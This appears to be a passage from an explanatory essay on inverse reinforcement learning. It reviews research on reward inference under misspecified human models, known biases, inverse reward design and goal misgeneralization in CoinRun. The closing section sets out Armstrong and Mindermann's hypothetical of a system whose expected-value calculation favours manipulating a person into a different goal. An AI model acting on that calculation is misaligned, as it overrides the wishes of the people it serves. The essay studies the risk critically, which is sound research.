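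AIRL, one of the methods Szot and colleagues tested, learns a separate shaping term that is meant to absorb whatever depends on the training dynamics, so that the reward stays usable under new dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe a test by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy from an imitation method without this separation failed completely, but the robot learned a new way to crawl using AIRL's reward.

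AIRL's theoretical guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, so it doesn't cover a driver who dislikes an action in itself, such as paying a toll. In that case, changes in the reward for the action can offset changes in the shaping term, and the learner can't separate the two.

### A more hopeful result, under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that better models of people can lead to better rewards. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the ones the learner infers. Let D be the average relative entropy between the person's action probabilities and the model's. Then, on average over datasets,

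‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

The constant c measures how sharply the log of the action probabilities curves as the reward parameters change. The result requires c to be positive for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine the true parameters uniquely.

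Without the condition on c, a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. A real bias is unlikely to fall so precisely on those actions, but a simple navigation task also violates the condition.

The bound is less informative when the error is in the discount factor. In that case Hong and colleagues prove that

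D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̂ is the model's. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the right-hand side is 400. Even a model that gave each of the person's actions a probability of one in a million would have a relative entropy below 14.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bounds. Hong and colleagues tested simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control over events. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten players, treated it as the true human policy, and then tried models that mixed it with a nearly optimal one. The closer the model was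 to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

In each experiment the reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The inferred reward therefore couldn't contain large, canceling rewards like those in the café example, which helps explain why the two groups of researchers reached such different conclusions. Good models of people seem to help when the designer already knows most of the reward's structure. But Hong and colleagues give no bound on how well the inferred reward performs in a new environment, because some environments would magnify even a small error.

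### Can a known bias help?

A person's biases can make their preferences easier to infer if the learner knows what the biases are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases by changing parts of the equation a planner uses to calculate values. For example, an optimistic person overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person considers only the next few steps.

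They first tested these simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For all but one type of bias, a learner with enough data and the right model could infer more about the reward from behavior with some strength of that bias than from perfectly rational behavior.

In one driving example, a driver has to merge between two cars, and four possible reward functions differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. Learning which reward function is correct would provide 1.386 nats of information.

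| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information from the behavior | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The similarity scores come from a different inference method, which also did better with the short-sighted drivers.

When Chan and colleagues assumed ordinary Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never consider a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes foresight concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one, or better. In a new place where both are equally close, it may choose the small one.

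The model doesn't have to be exact. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they had no way to check real people's true rewards. They point out that an experimenter who infers a person's true reward must already have assumed something about that person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same problem, which also affects the choice of which bias to model.

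A person's beliefs are easier to check than their goals. Suppose a driver takes a tunnel, which takes 15 minutes, instead of a bridge, which takes 10, because they believe the bridge takes 30. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs infers that the driver would give up at least 5 minutes to avoid the bridge. If the designer asks the driver how long each crossing takes, the learner can infer only that the driver wouldn't give up more than 15 minutes to use the bridge, so they might even like it. The designer still has to assume that the driver reports their beliefs accurately and acts on them.

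The economists' anchor action relies on another assumption of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in installments. The researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. They predicted that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would raise more money. The assumption could be wrong if readers have better things to do on some evenings than on others, because the value of stopping would then vary.

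### When two features come apart

An inferred preference can also fail in a new situation even when the person made no mistakes. Suppose every fast road in the recordings is also well lit. The driver's choices may show that the weights for speed and lighting add up to 2, but they can't show what each weight is. A fast road with no lights across the river is worth 2 if the driver cares only about speed and 0 if they care only about lighting.

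Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address a similar problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, using a designer's written reward function as evidence instead of demonstrations. In their main example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but doesn't think about lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight through.

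Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the training environment. If w is the vector of true weights, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β w · μ)

where μ is the feature counts of the behavior that this reward function produces in the training environment. The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward function that leads to good behavior there. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights.

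No behavior in the training environment touches lava, so the count for lava is always zero and its weight has no effect on the probability. If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, its beliefs about lava don't change. The robot still doesn't know whether lava is good or bad, but it no longer assumes that lava doesn't matter to the designer just because the designer didn't mention it.

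The robot then chooses the route with the best worst case over a sample of likely weights. Since some of those weights make lava very bad, the robot goes around it. Like other pessimistic methods, this one can be too cautious. It would choose a familiar road worth 0.5 over the unlit road, even though the unlit road could be worth as much as 2.

A similar failure occurred in an experiment without any demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. They did this less often when the coin had been placed at random in a small share of the training levels.

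The CoinRun agents learned their behavior by reinforcement from a reward that was correct throughout training. In IRL, the learner has to infer the reward, so the error can arise earlier, in the reward itself. Demonstrations from the original CoinRun levels would fit a reward for reaching the coin just as well as a reward for reaching the right-hand wall.

The same problem can arise when a language model learns a reward from written demonstrations. If every good answer in the demonstrations is long, the learned reward may favor length, and people may not notice until someone asks a question that needs a short answer. The language-model experiment by Kim and colleagues provides little evidence about this problem, because its test involved the same five arithmetic tools as the demonstrations.

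### What if the person has no preference yet?

Inverse reward design assumes that the true weight for lava exists and that the robot doesn't know it. But for some unfamiliar situations, a person may have no existing preference that the learner could discover. The experiment with social security numbers suggests that people sometimes work out how much they value something only when someone asks, and that irrelevant information can affect their answer.

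Armstrong and Mindermann cite other evidence that people's judgments of their own values and rationality are unstable. The order of survey questions can change people's answers about their values. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one side.

Suppose a city introduces driverless taxis and a system has to decide whether a commuter would want to share one with strangers. If the commuter says yes when asked about cost first and no when asked about privacy first, asking more questions may not reveal a single underlying answer. Someone has to decide which answer should count, or whether the commuter should try a shared taxi before the system draws a conclusion.

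In later essays, Armstrong described a related problem, model splintering, in which a concept that is clear in familiar situations can become ambiguous in new ones, as "careful driving" does in a car without a steering wheel. He proposed that an AI system should find several ways to extend the concept, then act cautiously or ask people which one they mean. This at least prevents the system from settling on one meaning without telling anyone. But if people's answers depend on how the system asks, the system may partly create the preference it is trying to learn.

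A system that can influence people may have an incentive to manipulate them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can either leave a person alone or manipulate them into pursuing a different goal. Suppose the person's original preferences can earn at most 10, while the new goal is easy to satisfy and can earn 100. The system assigns a 5 percent probability to the person truly wanting the new goal once they start pursuing it. If the manipulated behavior still earns 6 under the original preferences, its expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7. Manipulation therefore has a higher expected value than leaving the person alone, even though, by the system's own estimate, the person probably doesn't want the new goal.

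To detect such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behavior satisfies those preferences much less than it could. This definition covers manipulative advertising, but it has no natural baseline. A system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational would also count as overriding their preferences, and one that took control of an irrational person's decisions could count as helping. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet represent a person's interest in making their own decisions.
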